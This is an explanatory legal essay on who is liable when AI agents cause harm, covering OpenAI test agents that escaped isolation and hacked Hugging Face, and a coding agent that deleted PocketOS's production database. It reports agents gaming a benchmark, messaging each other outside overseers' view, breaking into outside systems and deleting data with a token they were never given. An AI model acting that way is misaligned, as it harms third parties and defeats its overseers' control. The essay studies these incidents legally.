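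The public may be less forgiving than the criminal law. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system share responsibility for a failure, people shift it towards the human. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system told a person to make money, the person decided to hack banks, and participants blamed the person more. This is weak evidence about the reverse case, in which the human asks for money and the AI system chooses the crime.

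### AI agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a different safeguard in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to use unlawful means even when the user asks. They call an agent that obeys its principal but ignores the law an "AI henchman". They are particularly worried about governments, because an official who wants to break the law usually needs staff to carry out the orders, and some staff refuse. In the die-roll experiments, replacing the human agents with GPT-4 would have removed most of the refusals, which supports that concern.

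The main objection is that the law is often too uncertain for a program to follow. A statute may depend on what is "reasonable" or on facts that the agent cannot check, and courts may disagree about what it means. Mondaq's *US DOJ Signals Criminal Risk for AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing Tools* notes that courts have reached no clear consensus on shared pricing software. If an agent refused whenever it was unsure what was legal, it would be of little use to a landlord with a lawful question about rents, but if it went ahead, it would be making a legal judgement that its user might have to answer for.

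Human employees face the same uncertainty, and the law still expects them to refuse plainly illegal orders. An agent could refuse such orders too without resolving every disputed question. Omitting $40,000 of known income from a tax return and emailing a competitor to agree on a minimum price are both clear cases. However, the guardrail tests suggest that a general reminder to behave well would not be enough for many models. Developers would probably have to train models to refuse and test them on particular kinds of lawbreaking.

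Requiring AI agents to obey the law would also not prevent the high prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, because each agent was probably acting lawfully. Legislators would have to change the law first, perhaps by restricting the data that pricing software may use, as the RealPage settlement does.

An agent can ask its manager about doubtful cases. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a simulated trading agent to obey all relevant laws and consult its manager whenever it is unsure what is legal or ethical. Such questions take time, but they make it harder for the manager to claim ignorance, since anyone who approves a doubtful trade after being asked about it has chosen the means as well as the goal.

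## AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Nobody had told them to do it. A human who did the same thing would have committed a crime, but it is unclear whether American law makes anyone liable when software does it unasked.

### A test with impossible tasks

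According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do without them.

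OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what these agents did instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

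About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's software, used login details that some of its users had left exposed online, and ran commands on dozens of its servers.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the flags. However, they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but also describes agents that kept attacking because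 of what they believed about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

The evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not fully explain why they acted. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. But the agents' concern with the scoring appears throughout the records. The motive matters legally because an employer's liability depends partly on whose purpose an employee was serving.

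According to the records, many agents also recognised the problem. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was still to find a solution. Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Under agency law, one helper cannot authorise another to do what the principal never allowed. A few agents refused to take part, one because it considered the attack "clearly unethical".

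### Who was harmed

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal login details, a database and some source code repositories at Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports two more, smaller victims, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service that OpenAI did not name. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research computers.

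None of these outsiders had consented. OpenAI had no permission from anyone to enter Hugging Face's private systems, whereas a Comet user who sends an AI agent to Amazon at least has an account there and some right to use it. The login details belonged to other people, and leaving login details where strangers can find them does not give those strangers permission to use them.

Companies other than OpenAI have also lost control of their agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic reported that some of its agents had escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Meta has disclosed similar incidents. A later lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists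 more: an AI agent entered an Australian government healthcare database, another got around a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

### The missing intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, requires intent. Even its provision on reckless damage requires the entry to be intentional. If a human tester had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, a prosecutor could have used the note as strong evidence of intent. The same note from an AI agent is less useful, because the act applies only to people and organisations, and the Ninth Circuit has called such an agent a tool.

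OpenAI is an organisation and can break the act. It developed, deployed and used the agents, and ran them on its own systems, so it would struggle to argue that somebody else entered Hugging Face's servers. Perplexity succeeded with that argument in its dispute with Amazon. OpenAI's defence is that no human at the company directed the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

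Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If an employee broke into another firm's computers, the employer might be vicariously liable. When an AI agent does it, no employee has done wrong, so the company can be liable only for its own conduct. If it did not intend the break-in and took reasonable care to prevent one, the victim has nobody to sue.

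In a 2024 article, Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which people are strictly liable. No American court has done this yet, so liability still depends largely on whether the company took reasonable care.

### What OpenAI knew

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch applies negligence law to harm caused by AI agents. Negligence does not require intent to harm, and a court could compare several decisions by OpenAI's staff with those of a reasonably careful company. The staff chose to test models that were good at hacking, decided which safeguards to leave off, and restarted the tests after the agents had caused trouble.

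The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable, but nobody at OpenAI needed to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI's account and the Axios report show how much warning the company had.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left each other messages | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant the messages were |
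| 27 June | Used the messages to move through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | The security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 8–10 July | Restored their message board and internet access, and found the exposed login details | Staff did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
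| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

Three points count in OpenAI's favour. It had tested the barrier around the agents, and they got through by combining previously unknown flaws in another company's software. The two alerts in June and July concerned OpenAI's own network. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to leave off safeguards, since a developer that never tests a model at full strength may not learn which safeguards it needs.

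The agents' internet access in May is harder to excuse. OpenAI had set these agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Once staff knew that the agents could get online, it was foreseeable that one might attack someone else's software. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

A plaintiff would also have to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI's own analysis would help. OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the standing instructions and controls from ChatGPT. Both results come from tests that OpenAI ran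 after the attack, and it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the version available in July might have missed more. Even so, the results suggest that precautions OpenAI already used elsewhere would have made a large difference.

The biggest obstacle for Hugging Face might be the kind of loss it suffered. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused such damages to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Much of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent investigating and repairing it, which a court could well class as a purely financial loss. The hacking laws let victims recover such costs, but intent is again a problem under those laws. Negligence law therefore narrows Weil's gap but does not close it for every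 victim.

### Judging the agents as if they were employees

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They propose that the law apply objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind. The law could compare the software's conduct with that of a reasonable person, or treat the company behind it as intending the foreseeable results of using it.

The first standard is easy to apply to ExploitGym. A reasonable security tester given an impossible task would report that it is impossible, not break into another company to find out how the test is scored. Under this standard, the agents' conduct fell far short, and OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that neither it nor the agents had a guilty mind. Judges could develop negligence law in this direction on their own, but they have much less freedom with a criminal statute that contains the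 word "intentionally", so Congress would have to change the hacking law.

The comparison with a human tester also leads to the view that AI agents are like employees. If OpenAI had hired 700 people to practise on test software and they had attacked Hugging Face to improve their marks, Hugging Face would have sued OpenAI as their employer. OpenAI would probably have replied that they were on a "frolic", the legal term for acting outside the scope of their employment.

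David Vladeck considered that reply in a 2014 article about machines and liability. He argued that a machine on a frolic of its own has no principal, because it is no longer carrying out anyone's wishes. He still wanted victims to be compensated, so he proposed strict liability for driverless car accidents that could not be attributed to anyone's fault. But if he is right about the frolic, the employer analogy fails when software does something its owner would never have wanted.

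The Hugging Face agents do not fit this claim well. OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement, and cheating made the measurement worthless. But OpenAI had also given the agents the goal of passing, and by METR's account, they were still pursuing that goal when they attacked. A salesman who invents orders to meet his target also harms his employer, yet courts do not usually treat him as acting outside his job, since he is doing the work he was given, though in a forbidden way.

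But some evidence suggests that the agents had departed from their assigned work. One agent noted that the group had "diverged" from its original task. Others ran experiments because the results might help the rest of the group, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. An employee who abandons his own work to help colleagues cheat is closer to being on a frolic, although these agents were helping one another pass the same test.

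California's courts put less weight on the employee's purpose than the Restatement does. They ask whether the harm was a typical risk of the employer's business, or so unusual that it would be unfair to count the loss among the business's costs. Hacking is a typical risk of testing agents that hack, particularly after the same agents have escaped once. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably be liable for human testers who did what these agents did.

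Vladeck's claim has a more basic weakness. The frolic rule is tolerable because the employee remains personally liable, so the injured person can still sue someone. Software can't pay damages, so applying the rule to it would leave the victim with less than if a human had caused the harm. The rule also never excuses an employer's own carelessness, so OpenAI would still be responsible for ignoring the warnings in May and June even if all 700 agents had gone on a frolic.

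### The private lawsuits

The first lawsuit over the attack came from a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than from Hugging Face. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It wants the court to stop the company's agents from hacking anyone else, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

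LASST relies on California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them. The phrase about causing access helps LASST because OpenAI started the agents. "Knowingly" is harder to prove, because OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only afterwards.

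To answer this, LASST cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI knew, because knowledge is part of LASST's own case and the law only removes a defence. LASST could argue that a company knows enough if it knows its hacking agents have escaped and lets them continue. This is a form of the trading-program rule from Singapore, and the argument would be stronger if the June alert had shown agents attacking an outsider.

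LASST may also be the wrong plaintiff. The computer-crime law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, so an advocacy group would need another way to enforce it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

In November four other advocacy groups, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, prepared a broader complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups seek a court order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. They face a similar obstacle, because that law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge.

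### California's lawsuit

California does not have to show any loss of its own. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same law and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids the problem of intent by concentrating on what OpenAI's managers did before the attack.

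Bonta alleges that OpenAI was required to develop its models safely, secure and monitor its tests, and tell the truth about its precautions. He argues that it failed at all of these by removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, missing signs that agents had escaped, breaking its own internal policies and assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

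How much that number matters depends on what OpenAI counted. An agent that reads a forbidden file inside a test and an agent that attacks a hospital would both be losses of control. If many of the 80 incidents came before July and involved outside computers, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Incidents after July do not prove what it could have foreseen, but they support Bonta's request for an order to prevent more incidents.

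He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. But OpenAI says it discovered this through an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, and the next day connected the alert to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. In both accounts, the agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended several days before OpenAI reacted.

The nuisance claim is more unusual. In a 2017 decision about lead paint, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Knowledge of the danger was enough, even though they had not wanted to poison children. Bonta could make a similar argument about OpenAI's knowledge of its models. But the paint was still on the walls of many houses, while the attack on Hugging Face is over, so he has to show that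 OpenAI's testing is still a danger to the public.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profit from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also asking for civil penalties, which would go to public funds, not Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

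The argument that other labs' agents also misbehaved may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because if every lab had seen this happen, each had reason to expect it. Common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI is in a weaker position than the tugboat owner, since it already had the monitoring and had not switched it on for this test.

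All of these cases are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care or breached it.

### The federal government's position

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, which leaves the companies behind them responsible for what the agents do. His position does not bind the courts, but it matters in the commission's own cases because a company can break the federal ban on deceptive practices without intending to deceive anyone. Only the commission can enforce that ban, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover its costs.

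If Weil is right, this policy has a gap, because the threat of a lawsuit deters nobody when the victim has no valid claim. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills to make developers liable.

On 9 October, soon after Anthropic disclosed the false police report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility". These reports would help future plaintiffs, because a company that has reported one escape to the government cannot easily claim that the next was unforeseeable. Companies therefore have a reason to describe each incident as narrowly as they can.

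## A deleted database and the new liability laws

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the AI agent that deleted PocketOS's data in April 2026 harmed the company it was working for. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Four companies had some part in the loss, so the case is a useful test of the laws that California, the European Union and members of Congress have written for harm caused by AI.

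### Nine seconds

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the tool was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. Some login details did not match, and the tool tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

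To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password between programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway did not restrict tokens to particular jobs, so this one could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database that PocketOS's customers relied on, and Railway stored the backups on the same volume. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old.

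The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had replied soon after the deletion that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both companies say the data has since been restored. The lasting damage was therefore mostly lost working time at PocketOS and the rental businesses.

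When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent composed it after the deletion, and it may not describe what produced the action. The record of the command is more reliable evidence.

The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent deleted the database without using it, so the rule did not literally apply. But a human helper would have understood that a ban on irreversible changes to code also rules out deleting the database, and agency law expects this kind of inference.

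### Who could have prevented it

| Company | Role | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User | Kept the token where the agent could not read it, and kept a recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor | Developer of the coding tool | Required a person's approval before any command that deletes stored data |
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | Trained the model to stop and ask before using login details that nobody gave it for the task |
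| Railway | Cloud provider | Limited each token to its purpose, asked for confirmation, and stored backups separately |

Some commentators put part of the blame on PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the failure to the agent's production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation faults a decision to grant it. That criticism is only partly fair, since Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The missing backup is harder to excuse, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane had customers who could not run their businesses without his software.

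Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode that was supposed to stop its agent from making changes. Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they affected every customer with live data on its service. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had, and that access usually determines how much damage is possible.

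A confirmation step at Railway would probably have been the easiest fix, but only if the agent could not complete it by itself. Crane suggests, for example, a text message to a person.

### What the contracts leave

PocketOS could first sue Cursor or Railway for breach of contract. Software companies' standard terms usually exclude liability for lost data and lost profits and, like OpenAI's consumer terms, cap other damages at roughly what the customer has recently paid. Courts generally enforce such limits between businesses. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but nobody at these companies meant to delete the database.

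The model's developer may be even harder to hold liable. A company that uses Claude through Cursor may have a contract only with Cursor, which has its own contract with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute complains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that the largest developers use such contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can do little to test or repair the model.

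The rental businesses have a contract with PocketOS and presumably none with the other three. A limit in Cursor's terms does not bind them, but without a contract they would have to sue in tort, where American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which the law group LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI, is the only American measure discussed here that is already law. The statute, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and stops them from blaming the system's autonomy. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" when the governor signed it, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

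If PocketOS sued Cursor or Anthropic, neither could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. The same law would apply to PocketOS if a rental business sued it, because PocketOS used the agent. The law probably would not apply to Railway, which only received the agent's command and did not develop, modify or use the AI. Railway could still blame the agent, but it would have to defend the design of its tokens.

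The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of others. Cursor could not argue that Claude did it, but it could argue that no reasonable company would expect a token for web domains to delete a database. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, but with the second the company must at least discuss what its staff knew and decided.

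AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. PocketOS would still need a valid claim, usually for negligence. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee states the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. If the loss came to $100,000 and a jury put 40% of the fault on PocketOS for its missing backup, PocketOS could recover at most $60,000 from the other parties at fault.

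### Europe's exclusion of business data

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes clear that software, including cloud software, is a product. The manufacturer is strictly liable for damage caused by a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows that this is likely. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

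None of this would help PocketOS even if it were a European company, because only natural persons can claim. The directive treats the destruction of data as damage, but not if the data served a professional purpose. This exclusion is stricter than the one for physical property, which covers only property used exclusively for professional purposes. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and private life can therefore claim for the laptop, but not for a file used for both.

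A traveller whose booking disappeared would also struggle to claim under the directive. The booking was part of PocketOS's business data, and having to pay more for a car at short notice is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover on its own.

Crane mentions another user who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation and personal files. In the EU, that user might win a claim under the new rules, at least for the personal files. The claim would cover the cost of recovering them, but would not include files the user could restore for free from a backup.

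The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped businesses as well as individuals. It would still have required fault, but in some cases courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

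Businesses must therefore rely on their contracts and on national law, which varies. Some German courts, for instance, have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that stored it. That helps a company that owns the disk, but PocketOS stored its data on Railway's service.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) records. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives a victim four possible claims against a developer:

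- careless design
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- failure to live up to an express promise about the product
- a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, for which the developer is liable even if it exercised "all possible care"

"Developer" includes anyone who designs, codes or substantially modifies an AI system, so Anthropic and Cursor would probably qualify. A product's design includes any unexpected behaviour, so they would find it harder to dismiss the deletion as a surprise. A plaintiff who claimed careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a version of Cursor that asks a person before deleting storage.

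The claim about Cursor's promises might be easier. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" actions that would destroy a production environment. Cursor could reply that "can" is not a guarantee. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a misleading claim of this kind under existing law. Brinsa notes that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, supported the 2024 case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do, but opposed a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews.

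The bill covers financial injury, so it would remove one of PocketOS's biggest obstacles. It would also make any contract term that "unreasonably limits liability" unenforceable. But its section on lawsuits lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as possible plaintiffs, though the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and describes harm to businesses as a concern. As written, the bill might give PocketOS no right to sue for losses it covers.

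PocketOS would be a "deployer" under the bill, because it used the system for its own business. Deployers are liable if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, and PocketOS did neither. If the owner of a rental business sued PocketOS along with Cursor, a court would have to dismiss PocketOS as long as Cursor was within its jurisdiction and able to pay. If Cursor could not pay, PocketOS could be liable in its place. This protects victims when a developer is insolvent, but a small company could have to pay for a defect it had no means of finding.

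### Hacking and harm to third parties

On 29 September 2026 Hawley announced another bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is separate from Warner's AI AGENT Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. On 1 October, Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to introduce the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as already introduced.

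The bill responds to agents that attack other people's computers, so it fits the PocketOS incident badly. The agent used PocketOS's token on PocketOS's account, and deleting your own data is not hacking. Even if the bill covered the incident, recklessness would be hard to prove. Crane says he did not know what the token could do, which would make him careless at most. Cursor's earlier bug is better evidence of a known risk, but the company would surely argue that one bug gave it no reason to expect this failure. According to Stanciuc, the bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence than to recklessness.

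Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, in October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

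This draft would do more for the rental businesses than for PocketOS, which was the agent's user and not an outsider. That priority is sensible because PocketOS chose the tool, could read about its faults and could have kept its own backup, while its customers may not have known that an AI agent was working on the system.

At least one proposal would make it harder to sue AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 that would give developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors and engineers use their products, as long as the developers publish certain technical information, PYMNTS reports.

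### Negligence and strict liability in numbers

These proposals differ mainly in whether a developer that took reasonable care must still pay. Judge Learned Hand gave negligence a simple economic test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $10,000. A $4,000 safety check would halve that chance and reduce the expected loss by $5,000. Because the check saves more than it costs, a developer that omits it is negligent. If the developer performs the check, the victim bears the remaining $5,000 expected loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

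| Developer's choice | Developer's expected cost, negligence | Victim's expected cost, negligence | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Victim's expected cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Check | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $0 |

The developer saves money by performing the check under either rule, so strict liability does not automatically make a developer more careful, although its supporters often imply that it does. This assumes that courts always discover a missing check. If victims could prove the omission only 30% of the time, a developer who skipped the $4,000 check would expect to pay $3,000 under a negligence rule, so skipping it would be cheaper. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove the omission, so performing the check still saves the developer money.

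Strict liability also affects whether a developer sells the product. Suppose the developer earns $7,000 from the customer before paying for the check or any losses. Under negligence it keeps $3,000. Under strict liability it would lose $2,000, so it must raise its price or withdraw the product. If the victim is also the customer, the higher price mostly replaces a risk the customer already carried. If the victim is a stranger, strict liability moves the cost from someone who gains nothing from the product to the people who use it. Strict liability therefore matters more to the rental businesses than to PocketOS.

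### Arguments over strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, emphasises the difficulty of proof, because the company that built a model holds the evidence about its design and training. At a Senate hearing in September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. According to Roll Call, he thought existing tort law was flexible enough for many AI cases, but that intent would be hard to prove under the hacking laws.

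Courts could also develop strict liability on their own. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai distinguishes two kinds. The first is the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which Weil would apply to advanced AI. It comes from an 1868 English decision that made anyone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes liable for the damage if it does. Desai thinks the rule fits a company that loses control of software it was supposed to keep isolated. But the rule does not cover common activities, and programmers use coding agents every day, so PocketOS could hardly rely on it.

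The second kind covers defective products, and courts have begun to apply it to AI. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide, the court let a product liability claim go ahead. However, product liability traditionally covers injuries and damaged property, and does not usually compensate a company for lost business.

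One objection to strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to take precautions, such as keeping a backup. A court can correct this by reducing a careless victim's award, as California courts do in negligence cases. Another objection is that the developer may know very little about where its product will run. Anthropic could not have known that an unrelated file at PocketOS contained a token with unlimited powers. But it could still train its models to ask before using login details from unrelated files, so its limited knowledge of PocketOS's systems is a better reason to share the loss with Railway than to excuse Anthropic altogether.

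Several Republican senators at the hearing worried about falling behind China. Higher costs could slow American developers, though Roll Call reports no estimate of how much. That concern is weaker for sales within the United States, because the AI LEAD Act would also apply to foreign developers, who would have to appoint a US resident to accept legal papers before offering their systems there.

The Future of Life Institute's own model bill avoids some of these objections by applying only to catastrophes that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only developers of the largest general-purpose models would be liable, and they could not make other companies cover the cost. The bill would not have helped PocketOS, whose loss was far below the threshold. Smaller losses are likely to be much more common,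 and a victim who has lost $50,000 is more likely to find that a lawsuit over a complicated AI system would cost more than it recovered.

### What insurers cover

The developer would insure against the remaining $5,000 of expected loss under strict liability, and the potential victim would do so under negligence. The developer knows more about how often its agent fails, while the victim knows more about what its data is worth.

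Neither can count on an ordinary insurance policy. Most American businesses carry general liability insurance for injuries and damage to other people's property, but the standard form defines tangible property to exclude electronic data and also excludes claims for the loss of that data. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, covering any actual or alleged use of AI, for directors' liability and professional error policies.

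Cyber insurance is a closer match, since it often pays for restoring data and for income lost in the meantime. Some policies require an attack or unauthorised access, which would be hard to show when a company's own tool used the company's own token. Others also cover accidental failures. If a policy covers mistakes by employees, the company and its insurer might dispute whether a coding agent counts as an employee.

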